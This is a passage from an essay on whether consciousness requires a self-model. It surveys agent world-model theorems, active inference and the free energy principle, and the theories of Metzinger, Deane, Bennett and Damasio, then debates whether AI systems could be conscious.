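√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ].

For a transition that happens half the time and a failure rate of 0.1, this comes to about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals 51 steps deep, and about 0.03 if it can handle goals 501 steps deep.

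The proof works like a bet. The agent must return to state *s* and take action *a*, say, 100 times, and its first move commits it to betting either that *s*′ will follow at most *r* times or that it will follow more often. A competent agent picks the more likely option. The questioner raises *r* from zero in steps until the agent switches its bet. If it switches around *r* = 30, the probability of reaching *s*′ is about 0.3. An agent whose choices carried no information about that probability would switch at the wrong value of *r* and lose too many bets.

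A second theorem in the same paper shows that an agent whose goals concern only the next step can be optimal even if nothing about the probabilities can be recovered from its choices, since it only has to know which action is best. This agrees with what reflexes and habits can do without a model. The information becomes necessary when one step has to prepare for another. In a simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues found that the probabilities recovered from agents' choices were accurate on average even though the agents failed completely on some goals. The recovered probabilities were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals.

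The theorem does not show that the agent uses the information to predict anything. Richens and colleagues acknowledge this. They prove that the agent's policy, meaning its whole pattern of choices, contains a model, but they leave open how the agent produces those choices. A huge table of responses would qualify if its entries were good enough. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes, however, that such a table is practical only in fairly simple environments. In a rich environment, a compact system that works out what each action would lead to is much more plausible, but this argument is about resources and is not part of the proof.

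Animals cannot observe the whole state of their surroundings or their own bodies. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and act partly at random, provided that *δ* is below one half. The extension applies to goals about the real state of the world, because an agent whose goals concern only its own observations can be optimal without knowing what state produced them. This condition seems to suit organisms, since survival depends on actual blood sugar rather than sensed blood sugar. A more serious limitation is that the goals have no deadline, and the best strategy in the proof is to move about at random until the right state turns up. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if delay were penalized. Organisms face such a penalty because they can starve while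 they wait.

All these theorems concern models of the environment, but the states *s* could also include hunger, blood sugar or an injured leg. If an agent could reach many different goals that depended on those states, its choices would have to contain information about how its actions change its body. This is the best mathematical support for claim A so far, but it applies only to animals that are flexible enough about their own needs, and we need experiments to find out which animals are. The thirsty rats that had never drunk sugar-water while thirsty failed to press a lever for it, a goal with only two steps. Richens and colleagues suggest that danger could have produced such flexibility, because an animal that might die at the first mistake cannot learn by repeated attempts.

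### How active inference chooses a plan

Active inference offers an account of how an organism might use a model to choose what to do, which the theorems do not. It begins with a generative model, a set of probabilities for how hidden states of the world and the body produce sensory signals. The model's two basic parts are the prior *p*(*s*), the probability of a hidden state *s* before any signal arrives, and the likelihood *p*(*o*|*s*), the probability of an observation *o* if that state holds.

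Consider an imaginary animal; all the numbers for it here are invented. According to its model, its blood sugar is low with a probability of 0.2, and its muscles tremble with a probability of 0.8 when blood sugar is low and 0.1 when it is not. The overall probability of trembling is then

*p*(*o*) = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The animal's muscles now tremble. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that its blood sugar is low rises to *p*(*s*|*o*) = 0.16/0.24, or about 0.67.

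With only two states the calculation is easy, but with many interacting states it soon becomes impossible to do exactly. According to active inference, the brain therefore keeps an approximate belief *q*(*s*) and adjusts it to make a quantity called variational free energy as small as possible:

*F* = KL[*q*(*s*) || *p*(*s*|*o*)] − ln *p*(*o*).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it equals Σ *q*(*s*) ln[*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*|*o*)], summed over the hidden states, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The term −ln *p*(*o*) is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the observation is improbable under the model. Since the divergence is never negative, *F* is never lower than the surprise.

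*F* can be calculated without *p*(*s*|*o*), which the brain cannot calculate, because *F* also equals Σ *q*(*s*)[ln *q*(*s*) − ln *p*(*o*, *s*)], where *p*(*o*, *s*) is the likelihood times the prior. If the trembling animal keeps its old belief that low blood sugar has a probability of 0.2, *F* is 1.89. If it changes the belief to 0.67, *F* falls to 1.43, which equals the surprise, and no further change of belief can lower it. The animal can still lower *F* by eating. Once it stops trembling, its new observation has a probability of 0.76 and a surprise of only 0.27. So the same quantity can govern both perception, which changes *q*, and action, which changes *o*.

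An animal could also make hunger less surprising by getting used to it, but it would then starve. To rule this out, the theory treats survivable bodily states as prior preferences. Deane describes these as expectations so precise that contrary evidence does not revise them, so the organism has to act to make them come true. "Expectation" is a technical term here and does not imply that a starving animal believes it is full. A prior preference replaces the single target value *x*\* in the homeostatic formula with a probability distribution over states, whose centre and precision can change with circumstances. Evolution provides the preferences about temperature and blood sugar. In *Losing Ourselves*, George Deane, Mark Miller and Sam Wilkinson add that organisms acquire other preferences during their lives, such as staying within a particular social circle, because these predict whether their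 bodily needs will be met.

Choosing a plan requires a further quantity, because the observations in question have not happened yet. This is expected free energy, which *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) gives in the form

*G*(*π*) = −E[ KL[*q*(*s*|*o*, *π*) || *q*(*s*|*π*)] ] − E[ ln *p*_C(*o*) ].

*π* is a plan, and E is an average over the observations that the plan would probably lead to. The animal's belief about future states under the plan is *q*(*s*|*π*) before those observations and *q*(*s*|*o*, *π*) after them. The first average is the information gained, because the divergence between the two beliefs is large if the plan would teach the animal a lot. In the second average, *p*_C(*o*) is the probability that the prior preferences give to an observation, so this average measures how well the plan would meet the preferences. Both averages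 have a minus sign, so a good plan has a low *G*. The *G* of a plan with several steps is the sum of the *G* of each step, as in *pymdp* (2022), which describes software for such models.

The animal then chooses a plan with the probability

*p*(*π*) = exp(−*γG*(*π*)) / Σ exp(−*γG*(*π*′)),

where the sum runs over all the available plans *π*′ and *γ* is the precision of its beliefs about plans. For a signal, precision is formally the inverse of the variance. For plans it determines how strictly the animal goes by its own estimates. At *γ* = 0 it ignores them and chooses at random, and as *γ* grows it almost always takes the plan with the lowest *G*. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* cites simulations in which this precision gives a plausible description of the firing of dopamine neurons.

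Suppose that our hungry animal sees food near a predator. It can eat, wait or flee.

| Plan | Information gained | Preferences met | *G* | Probability at *γ* = 1 | Probability at *γ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.2 | −3.2 | 3.0 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Wait | 0.6 | −2.6 | 2.0 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
| Flee | 0.0 | −2.5 | 2.5 | 0.31 | 0.12 |

The numbers under "Preferences met" are negative because they are logarithms of probabilities, and those nearer to zero are better. Fleeing meets the animal's preferences slightly better than waiting does, but waiting scores best overall because it will show the animal whether the predator has noticed it. At a precision of 1 the animal still goes for the food about one time in five, but at 4 it hardly ever does.

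When the animal is close to starvation, any plan without food meets its preferences less well. If this adds 1.5 to the *G* of waiting and of fleeing, eating becomes the best plan, with a probability of 0.51 at *γ* = 1. The animal does not need to have starved near a predator before, as it would if it relied on a list of responses. The formula is still a weighted sum, though, with *G* combining information and preferences on one scale, so a sceptic who thinks that animals weigh signals can accept all of this. The sceptic and a defender of claim A disagree about where the numbers in the table come from.

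### Where the self comes in

Some of those numbers describe the world, such as the chance that the predator has noticed anything, while others describe the animal, such as how long it can go without food and how fast it can run. If the animal has a sprained leg, fleeing is a worse plan than usual. The *G* of fleeing might rise from 2.5 to 4.0, which would lower the probability of fleeing at *γ* = 1 from 0.31 to 0.09. An animal with no representation of what its body can do would flee at the usual rate, even though the injury makes it easier to catch. The estimates that describe the animal are a self-model in the strict sense, because they are the part of the generative model that predicts the body's states and abilities.

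Seth and Friston (2016), in *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, explain how such predictions could control the inside of the body, an idea known as interoceptive inference. On their account, the brain moves an arm by sending the spinal cord a prediction of the signals that the muscles will produce once the arm has moved. Reflexes then move the arm until the signals match. The brain also has to turn down the precision of signals about the arm's present position, or they would correct the prediction. Seth and Friston propose that the brain controls the heart, the blood vessels and other organs in the same way. In the formula *u* = *k*(*x*\* − *x*), the brain's prediction supplies *x*\*, and the reflex brings *x* towards it. When somebody blushes with embarrassment, for instance, the blood vessels in the face widen to fulfil a prediction about the state of the body.

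Seth and Friston argue that a model of this kind should serve control first and accuracy second. An animal may well do better with a model that slightly overstates its hunger than with an exact one. However, they acknowledged in 2016 that nobody had yet found direct evidence for interoceptive inference. The older view that the brain simply sends commands to the organs can also explain blushing, and even the rise in cortisol before waking, as long as the brain can send those commands in advance.

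Getting to the kitchen before a painkiller wears off takes a model that reaches further ahead than one that regulates the heart from moment to moment. *Am I Self-Conscious?* (Friston, 2018) calls this property temporal thickness. Consequences come after actions, so a system that chooses actions for their consequences must have a model of the future. Friston adds that the model must also cover the past, because the present lies somewhere within its span. He illustrates the idea by comparing a virus with a vegan. Viruses respond adaptively through selection among them, because those with the wrong responses leave no descendants, whereas a vegan can compare several possible actions and reject the bad ones without carrying them out. Friston also identifies this capacity with consciousness, which is a much bigger claim.

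Temporal thickness is not enough for a self-model either. A chess player may plan many moves ahead without predicting anything about their own body. The woman with the tooth needs a temporally thick model that includes her body and predicts its state in an hour, both if she stays in bed and if she gets up.

Deane, Miller and Wilkinson propose an allostatic control model in which the system represents what it wants and what it can do. It represents its wants as prior preferences, which range from blood sugar levels to catching a train. It represents its abilities as estimates of how far it can bring about particular sensations by acting, and it learns these by comparing what it predicted with what followed. The estimates range over several timescales, so an estimate that I can take the next step feeds into an estimate that I can walk to the station. The wants also range over timescales. In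 one of their examples, a person with a twisted ankle sees a bear approaching. The pain favours keeping still, but the prediction of being eaten outweighs it, and the person runs.

Their more original suggestion is that *γ* depends on how quickly the system's prediction errors are shrinking compared with the rate it expected. If they shrink more slowly than expected, the present plan deserves less confidence and *γ* falls, whereas faster progress raises it. In the predator example, an animal whose recent plans have worked might choose at a precision of 4 and reliably wait, while one whose plans keep failing might choose at 1. The second animal's choices vary more, which gives it a chance to discover a better plan if its estimates of *G* are wrong. According to Deane, Miller and Wilkinson, we experience these adjustments as feelings, with frustration when we lose control and hope when we gain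 it. Failure in one area need not affect confidence in others, since a person can play the violin badly and remain confident of living well. When the loss of control seems to extend to everything, they think the result may be depersonalisation.

They describe this as a theoretical proposal, and cite other researchers' computer model as proof that someone could build such a system. But the rule for *γ* does not require much of a self. Persisting when errors shrink faster than expected is the same type of rule that takes *E. coli* towards sugar, and a single running average can implement it. A running average cannot predict that a sprained leg will make fleeing fail, so most of the support for claim A has to come from the other half of the proposal, the estimates of what the body needs and can do.

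### Oil drops and other survivors

The most common complaint about active inference is that it fits everything. It rests on the free energy principle, Friston's more general theory of systems that persist. Friston contrasts a drop of ink, which disperses in water within minutes, with a drop of oil, which keeps a measurable diameter and in that sense keeps returning to the same states. He argues that any such system must behave as if it were gathering evidence for its own existence, because the states it usually occupies are by definition the unsurprising ones. He calls this a deflationary account of everything that exists, and grants that it is a mathematical truism when said of adaptive living things. But if an oil drop minimises surprise, then minimising surprise cannot explain why animals survive so much more flexibly than oil drops do.

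Friston replies that animals minimise *expected* surprise, whereas oil drops, viruses and natural selection lack a temporally thick model and so do not choose between futures. Deane answers a related objection, that we cannot use the theory to tell which systems are conscious, by narrowing it to systems that estimate the precision of their own plans. Both replies give up some of the generality that made the principle attractive. Once the theory applies only to systems with a particular sort of model, an organism's existence no longer shows that it is one of them. Friston argues that it still does, because a system whose actions did not minimise surprise could not exist. This seems too quick, because an animal can make many bad choices before one kills it, so its existence proves only that it has avoided the fatal ones so far.

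The formula for choosing plans is also hard to refute by observing an animal's behaviour. Suppose researchers observe that a real animal near the predator eats on 60 per cent of occasions, waits on 30 per cent and flees on 10 per cent. They can set the precision, *γ*, to 1 and give the three plans a *G* of 0.51, 1.20 and 2.30, the negative logarithms of those frequencies, and the formula reproduces the behaviour exactly. The same method works for any frequencies above zero. Researchers also cannot work out the precision from choices in a single situation, because those choices depend only on the product *γG*. *G* values of 3.0, 2.0 and 2.5 at a precision of 4 predict the same behaviour as values of 12, 8 and 10 at a precision of 1.

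Defenders can answer that a principle differs from a theory built on it, and that only the theory has to be tested by experiment. Deane calls active inference a process theory, meaning an account of the mechanism a system uses to carry out the principle. Process theories make claims that can turn out to be false, including claims about particular cells. Seth and Friston, for instance, assign prediction errors to the superficial pyramidal cells of the cortex and predictions to the deep ones, and *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* describes simulations of the neural activity that such planning should produce. Researchers can also test the theory against behaviour if they fix the preferences beforehand, change one thing and predict the new choices.

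The information term is a natural target for experiments. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) identifies it as an especially clear difference between active inference and standard models of decisions under uncertainty. If the term is right, an animal should sometimes give up food to learn something, and the formula specifies how much. But the term has several versions, and an experiment that refuted one might not refute the others. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) reports that one version, which has influenced many computer models, grows under some conditions when the beliefs it compares become *more* alike, so maximising it would not promote exploration.

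None of these tests would single out the self-model, because an animal could be curious about its surroundings without representing itself. A better experiment would change what an animal's body can do in a way that is new to both the animal and its ancestors. Researchers could fit the animal with a harness that shortens its jump and let it practise jumping for food on level ground. Then they could chase it towards a gap it has always cleared. If it has revised a model of its own abilities, it should turn aside the first time, but if it has only learned new values for the jumps it practised, it should leap and fall short.

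## From a self-model to experience

If the animal in the harness turned aside at the gap, claim A would gain strong support, but we would still not know whether the animal felt anything. Claim B, that being conscious consists in having a self-model or at least requires one, needs separate arguments. A self-model alone seems unlikely to be enough for experience, since the limping robot had one and few people think it felt itself limping. Theorists who start from the self-model therefore add something to it. Metzinger adds the system's inability to recognise the model as a model, and Deane adds an estimate of how well the system's actions are working. Bennett and colleagues add a way for the system to tell its own actions from other events, while Antonio Damasio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth think the model has to be about a living body.

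### A model taken for reality

Metzinger's account concerns the phenomenal self-model, the part of a self-model whose content is conscious. In the definition that Deane quotes, it contains a person's current bodily sensations, their emotional situation and whatever thinking they experience. Metzinger adds the concept of transparency. A representation is transparent when its user cannot recognise it as a representation and so takes it for reality. Introspection reaches only the finished product of the brain's processing, not the earlier stages, so nothing in the experience of a hand marks the hand as a construction. Philip, the patient with the mirror box, felt an arm rather than a representation of one. A representation is opaque when its user can recognise it as one, as in a lucid dream, where the dreamer knows that the street and the passers-by are products of their own mind.

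A system with a transparent self-model experiences itself as being someone, not as having a model. Metzinger concludes that there are only organisms with such models, and that nobody has ever had a self in the sense of an inner thing. Martinez-Saito makes a similar proposal in *On-off synecdoche*. He distinguishes the physical self from the brain's simplified stand-in for it, and argues that people mistake the stand-in for the physical self because the brain has no independent way to check its models against what they represent. He also thinks the brain runs the stand-in only when it helps, which would explain why people are conscious at some times and not at others.

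Metzinger then adds a model of the self as directed at an object. When the woman in bed thinks of her tablets, her brain represents her, the tablets, and her desire for them. According to Metzinger, this gives experience its point of view. The model is also useful, because a system that represents its own desires and attention can redirect them.

But transparency cannot explain why some systems have experience and others don't. The limping robot's software uses a model of the robot's body without representing it as a model, so that model is also transparent in a loose sense. Metzinger excludes such cases by applying the term only to representations that are already conscious. For him, a conscious representation must, among other things, belong to a single model of the world and present that world as happening now. So transparency may explain why an experience seems to belong to somebody,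 but the other conditions have to explain why there is any experience at all. This fits his view that experience can occur without a sense of self, and it means his theory supports claim B less than his reputation suggests.

### Confidence in one's own actions

Deane asks why experience is felt. He starts from the model that active inference uses to choose plans, but he thinks experience requires more than choosing plans. The system must also estimate how reliably its own actions bring about the outcomes that sustain it. He calls this estimate subjective valuation. Technically, it is the precision of the system's model of its own actions, and the system sets it at many levels at once, from the next step to life in general.

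Deane links this estimate to feeling on the grounds that it gives every signal a meaning *for* the system. A stumble, for example, provides information about the position of a foot and also lowers the system's confidence in its walking. The estimate is subjective in that it can be wrong, so a system can be overconfident or give up too soon. Deane equates changes in the estimate with feeling good or bad, and he thinks these feelings give an animal a common measure for comparing goals on different timescales, such as finding food now and raising young over a season.

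The evidence he cites on pain fits this well. Patients who know they are receiving a painkiller report considerably more relief than patients who receive one without knowing it. So the pain people feel depends on what they expect as well as on tissue damage. But these studies show only that valuation changes the character of an experience people are already having, not that it makes a state conscious.

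Deane also uses the theory to judge which animals are likely to be conscious. The roundworm *C. elegans* predicts some of the sensory effects of its own movements, which stops those movements from setting off its reflexes. But when it is hungry, it just moves more and searches at random, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane therefore thinks the worm is unlikely to be conscious, and considers bats and young songbirds better candidates. Bats compare each echo with the call they sent out, and young songbirds correct their own song until it resembles a tutor's. However, a cached value is enough to send a bee back to a flower, so the bee's return is poor evidence for a deep model of control, let alone for experience.

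Software also poses a problem for the theory. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson pointed to a working computer model that estimates the precision of its own plans. Deane must either accept that such a program feels something or explain what it lacks. He could answer that the program's estimates do not span enough levels, but the theory does not specify how many levels feeling requires.

### Valence and the orders of self

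Bennett and colleagues begin further down, with organisms that do not yet represent anything. Some states of the world attract an organism and others repel it, because natural selection has removed the organisms that responded otherwise. This attraction and repulsion is valence. In the 2026 version of their paper they try to prove that a good learner must build everything else out of it. Let *E* be the set of all future courses of behaviour in which the organism stays alive, and Ω the subset that its present policy leaves open. The cost of the policy, in bits, is

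*F*₂ = log₂|*E*| − log₂|Ω|,

where the vertical lines mean the number of members. If there are 16 survivable futures and the policy leaves all of them open, the cost is zero. Now suppose that the organism has an inborn category it can never revise, and that the category rules out eight of those futures. The cost rises to 4 − 3 = 1 bit. The best possible learner would therefore treat only the signal of good or bad as fixed and construct its other categories as needed. On this view even "red" is a complicated pattern of attractions and repulsions.

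The proof is sound, but it applies only to ideal learners. Real animals have inborn categories, such as the salt-depleted rats' response to saltiness, because learning everything from scratch takes time they may not have. How red *feels* is a separate question.

An organism that learns in this way may develop a first-order self, which is whatever in the organism distinguishes changes it causes from changes it only observes. Bennett and colleagues illustrate the need for one with Bob, who has seen Alice in a raincoat only when it was raining. He could infer that it always rains when she wears a raincoat. But forcing her into the coat won't bring rain, because in the cases he observed, she chose to wear it. To predict correctly, Bob has to represent that he caused her to wear the coat this time. An animal faces the same problem when an image moves across its eye, since either the animal or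 a predator may have moved. Bennett and colleagues think that mammals and insects have first-order selves. They suspect that a first-order self requires a brain with a lasting structure, which an ant colony lacks.

A second-order self is an organism's prediction of how another organism predicts *it*. For example, a speaker may need to convey a yes or a no to a listener who takes signals either literally or in reverse. The speaker will succeed at most half the time without knowing which kind of listener this is, but can succeed every time by first sending a test signal and watching the response. A third-order self adds two more rounds of prediction and allows an organism to make commitments. If one partner could profit by exploiting the other's trust, a promise not to do so is worthless, however well the two understand each other, but that partner can be trusted after giving something up to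 remove the option.

According to Bennett and colleagues, phenomenal consciousness requires only a first-order self. They hold that access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning and report, requires a second-order self. They infer that experience without access is probably common in nature and that access without experience is implausible.

They use this hierarchy to argue that philosophical zombies, which they define as beings that act exactly like people but have no experience, are impossible. A zombie would have to talk as people do, which involves anticipating how listeners will interpret it. So it needs a second-order self, which in turn requires a first-order self. But there is something it is like to be an organism with a first-order self, so the zombie would be conscious.

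The argument depends on its last premise, which Bennett and colleagues support by arguing that an organism's processing is qualitative from the bottom up, because the organism never registers anything neutrally and then adds a value to it. But "qualitative" can mean either sorted into good and bad or felt, and the formal results concern only sorting. In their own example, a single cell drawn to glucose has valence but no first-order self, and so on their account no experience. Adding a marker for self-caused changes would then have to make the attraction felt, and it is hard to see why a better classification of causes should do that.

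### Feelings as perceptions of the body

Damasio looks for the source of feeling in what the brain represents. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he distinguishes sight and hearing, which map the world outside, from what he calls homeostatic feelings, such as hunger and pain, which map how the organism's own life is going. He argues that these feelings make a mind belong to somebody, and that without them there might still be images and sounds, but they would not be anyone's. He thinks Francis Crick had it backwards when Crick told him that consciousness, as our most distinguished ability, had to come from the most distinguished part of the brain, the cerebral cortex.

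As quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, Seth holds that emotion, mood and even the basic feeling of being alive correspond to perceptual predictions that help control the body. On this account, fear is a perception of the body's condition in a dangerous setting, just as seeing a cup is a perception of something on the table. Deane cites an experiment in which people who received false feedback that their hearts were beating faster more often perceived neutral stimuli as fearful. This would happen if the brain uses the apparent state of the body to interpret the world, but also if the participants noticed the feedback and adjusted their answers.

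The two versions affect claim B differently. Seth's predictive model of the body is a self-model in the sense used here, but Damasio's map of the body's present condition might be only an elaborate gauge, like the rats' measurement of sodium. If Damasio is right and his map is only a gauge, the simplest feelings would require a representation of the body but not a self-model, and claim B would be false even in its weaker form.

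Both versions also have to explain why the brain regulates blood pressure without any feeling, even though blood pressure matters as much to survival as hunger does. One answer is that feelings arise where the organism has to choose what to do, and nobody chooses how to constrict an artery. But then choosing explains part of what Damasio uses the body to explain.

### Evidence from the brainstem

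In the interview, Damasio says he is more confident than before because of patients who had completely lost consciousness. In every case he and his colleagues investigated, the damage was in the brainstem, the stalk between the brain and the spinal cord, which receives much of the information from the viscera. Large injuries to the cortex impair consciousness, but in his view they do not abolish it in the same way. *The “Id” Knows More than the “Ego” Admits* draws on older studies by Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper, who were struck by how little consciousness suffered when surgeons removed large areas of cortex under local anaesthetic. Even losing a whole hemisphere seemed to deprive patients only of "certain forms of information", although they still had the other hemisphere.

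Starr (2026), in *We May Have Been Looking For The Origin of Consciousness*, reports on a paper in which the neuroscientists Marshall Devor and Mark Baron argue that experience itself may arise in the brainstem. One of their main clues is that pain, unlike sight and hearing, has no dedicated area in the cortex. Stimulating the visual or auditory areas produces flashes or sounds, but stimulating the cortex rarely causes pain. Both findings would also hold if pain depended on several cortical regions working together, because stimulating one of them would not be enough.

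Their other clue comes from anaesthesia. The usual explanation is that anaesthetics suppress activity throughout the brain until the cortex can no longer sustain experience. *From molecule to oblivion* (Baron and Devor, 2023) describes an alternative based on animal experiments. Minute amounts of certain anaesthetics quickly knocked animals out, but only when injected into one small area of the brainstem. When the researchers destroyed that area, the animals were relatively insensitive to the same drugs given in the ordinary way. This is good evidence that the area can switch consciousness off, but poor evidence that consciousness resides there, because the animals that resisted the drugs must have been awake without it. Baron and Devor themselves proposed in 2023 that the components of anaesthesia take effect in distant parts of the nervous system, connected to this area by pathways.

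Children with hydranencephaly, who are born missing most or all of the cortex, offer a more direct test. Doctors often classify them as vegetative. The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker spent a week with five families, filmed the children for four hours and found them responsive to their surroundings. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* quotes his account, which also refers to an earlier study in which Alan Shewmon and colleagues examined four such children and judged them all conscious by ordinary neurological criteria. Starr notes that the children may recognise familiar people and show something like joy, but adds that behaviour cannot establish experience.

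The review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* considers the question open, but reports that most researchers still regard the upper brainstem as an enabling condition for consciousness and not as its source. Cottier (2026), in *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?*, compares the brainstem's role on this majority view to that of a power supply. The loss of consciousness after brainstem damage fits both views equally well, so children without a cortex matter more as evidence than patients with brainstem damage. If these children do have experiences, the experiences cannot depend on an autobiography or on elaborate plans. That would fit Merker's view that the upper brainstem combines a model of the body with its needs and possible actions. Deane welcomes the evidence because it suggests that feeling is basic, but it would be a difficulty for his account, since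 a child without a cortex presumably lacks most of the levels over which his subjective valuation is supposed to extend.

### Why should any of this be felt?

If one of these theories were right about everything a neuroscientist can measure, it would explain why a system represents itself as the subject of its states, protects an injured leg and reports being in pain. It would still seem possible to ask why any of this feels like something. The philosopher Joseph Levine called this the explanatory gap, and David Chalmers called the task of closing it the hard problem. In *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026) find the same gap in research on biological self-maintenance, which explains in detail how organisms organise and control themselves but leaves the transition to felt experience unexplained.

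Illusionists such as Daniel Dennett and Keith Frankish reply that the question rests on a mistake. In their view, experience as philosophers usually conceive it, with private qualities that no description of the brain could capture, does not exist. They think we should instead explain why people are so sure that it does. A transparent self-model is a promising mechanism. Someone whose brain represented pain without representing the processing behind it would report a simple quality that they could not analyse, and would find scientific accounts of that quality unsatisfying. The obvious objection is that appearance and reality coincide for experience. A mirage can look like water when there is none, but if it seems to someone that their tooth hurts, it hurts. Illusionists answer that "seems" here means only that the person's brain represents them as being in pain. The two sides disagree about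 whether that is all it means, so the objection will not persuade a convinced illusionist.

Identity theorists accept that pain is real and hold that it is a certain state of the brain or organism, as water is H₂O. On this view, we do not need to explain why pain accompanies that state, just as we do not need to explain why water accompanies H₂O. They locate the explanatory gap in our concepts, because we can think of the same state either by having it or by describing it. Saul Kripke objected that the comparison with water fails. Water might seem separable from H₂O because some other liquid could look and taste like water. But nothing could feel exactly like pain and not be pain, so the apparent possibility of pain without the brain state needs a different explanation. Identity theorists try to provide one by arguing that we have two concepts of the same state.

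Claim B would be true in its strong form if experience were identical with one of its proposed ingredients. Healthy people who are awake have a transparent self-model, confidence estimates, a marker for their own actions and a brainstem that monitors their viscera. Their experience therefore correlates with all of these, and the correlation cannot show which one it is identical with. Only cases where some of the ingredients are present and others are missing can show that.

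A third group accepts the gap. Chalmers suggests that basic laws of nature link physical organisation to experience, and others think that matter itself has an experiential side. Martinez-Saito combines a view of this second kind with his theory of the self-model. He admits he has no satisfactory answer to the hard problem and asks instead what distinguishes conscious from unconscious brain states. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, call this the mapping problem and argue that researchers can work on it without agreeing on what experience ultimately is. For this group, a self-model can be a condition of experience without being the same thing as experience. This position creates a problem for claim C, because if the physical organisation already accounts for everything an animal does, experience adds nothing for natural selection to favour.

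The gap between a self-model and experience may also come to look narrower. Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, recalls the nineteenth-century idea of an *élan vital*, a special spark that separates living from non-living things. Nobody found the spark or refuted it outright, but the idea became superfluous as biologists learned more about genes, evolution and molecules. Fleming expects our concept of consciousness to change in a similar way. Chalmers has long resisted this comparison. Vitalists doubted that physics could explain what organisms *do*, such as grow and reproduce, and biologists resolved that doubt by explaining those functions. Chalmers argues that explaining everything an organism does would still leave open why it has experience.

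### Does the self-model have to belong to a living body?

Metzinger describes transparency, and Deane confidence estimates, without referring to cells. Their theories are therefore compatible with computational functionalism, the view that carrying out the right computation is enough for having a mind, whatever carries it out. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, trace this view to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who noted that the same program can run on different machines and that animals with different bodies can share a mental state. On this view, a robot that has to keep its battery charged could be conscious if its software had the right kind of self-model.

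In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. If feelings are perceptions that help keep a body alive, he sees little reason to expect them in something that isn't alive. Ball reports in *Sorry Geoffrey Hinton, but AI isn't conscious* that Seth also doubts that anyone can separate what brains do from what they are. A program can move from one computer to another, but a neuron's signalling is part of the same chemistry that feeds and repairs the cell. Seth considers conscious AI unlikely if development continues on its present course, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things.

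In 2026 Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi published an article together in *Nature*. According to Fleming, they conclude that silicon-based AI is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes, and that researchers should assume by default that it is not. Fleming says they rely on the difference between intelligence and consciousness, on doubts about computational functionalism, and on theories that tie consciousness to a particular substrate. Those theories need not concern life. Tononi's own concerns the causal structure of a physical system, and an object could lack the right structure whether or not it was alive.

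Fleming criticizes the first of these arguments because Seth, Block and Tononi define intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Any ability an AI system displays then counts as a sign of intelligence, never of consciousness, so no experiment on its abilities could change their conclusion about whether it is conscious. Yet the science of human consciousness has progressed by finding functions that accompany experience, such as monitoring one's own thinking. Fleming and the philosopher Nick Shea also ask why consciousness alone should depend on biological detail when planning and imagination might depend on it too. They think experiments should settle this, and Fleming adds that if biology matters, engineers might one day reproduce the relevant features in silicon.

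Fleming is right that a definition should not settle the matter. But every participant in the human studies was alive, so the studies cannot show that the same functions would produce experience in something nonliving. This limitation helps Seth's side, but it also means the studies cannot show that life is necessary for experience.

Bishop and Nasuto offer a more radical argument against functionalism. They hold that computation is a description that observers apply to physical processes, whereas experience does not depend on anyone's description. In a robot, a sensor turns heat into a voltage, a converter calibrated by an engineer turns the voltage into a number, and the program works on the number. The program would process the number 12 in the same way whether it stood for a temperature or for the charge left in a battery. But running out of sugar kills an organism whether or not anyone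 interprets the shortage as bad. They also repeat John Searle's point that simulating a rainstorm does not make anyone wet.

Functionalists have an answer to each point. A simulated storm is not a storm, but a machine that simulates addition does add, and the dispute is over whether consciousness is more like the storm or the addition. Many functionalists also now regard computation as the causal organisation of a physical mechanism rather than as a description. Bishop and Nasuto object that somebody still has to decide where the mechanism ends and which of its states to distinguish. This is a fair objection, but it applies to organisms too. Biologists routinely draw boundaries around organisms, and Virgo and colleagues showed that the beliefs one can attribute to an agent depend on where one draws its boundary.

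In Chalmers's thought experiment for functionalism, surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. The person's behaviour never changes, so the woman with the tooth would still complain whenever the painkiller wore off. If her experience faded during the replacement, she would be alert and rational but completely wrong about whether anything hurt. Chalmers finds this so implausible that he concludes her experience would remain. A biological naturalist can reject the first step, the replacement of neurons with chips. If a neuron's behaviour depends on its metabolism, a chip that responded to everything as the neuron did might have to metabolise too, in which case it would hardly be a different substrate.

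The biological view also has a gap, since it is no clearer why metabolism should feel like something than why computation should. On Damasio's account, life is not sufficient for consciousness, because bacteria are alive and he does not think they are conscious. Defenders of the biological view claim only that life is necessary, so the dispute is partly about what counts as life. The blogger The Good Determinist (2026) points out in *Why and How Not to Build a Conscious Robot* that the functions by which organisms maintain themselves may not require biological material. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that Seth is open to consciousness in an artificial system that is in some relevant sense alive. A machine that rebuilt its own parts from raw materials, and fell apart if it stopped, might therefore satisfy both sides.

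Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth and several researchers at Google DeepMind, have tried to measure how much such commitments matter. They distinguished five levels at which consciousness might depend on a system: its behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relation to its environment. They then estimated the probability that current language models have the capacity for consciousness. Their estimates ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and how much weight they gave each level. They warn that these estimates illustrate how sensitive the result is to assumptions and are not findings about the models.

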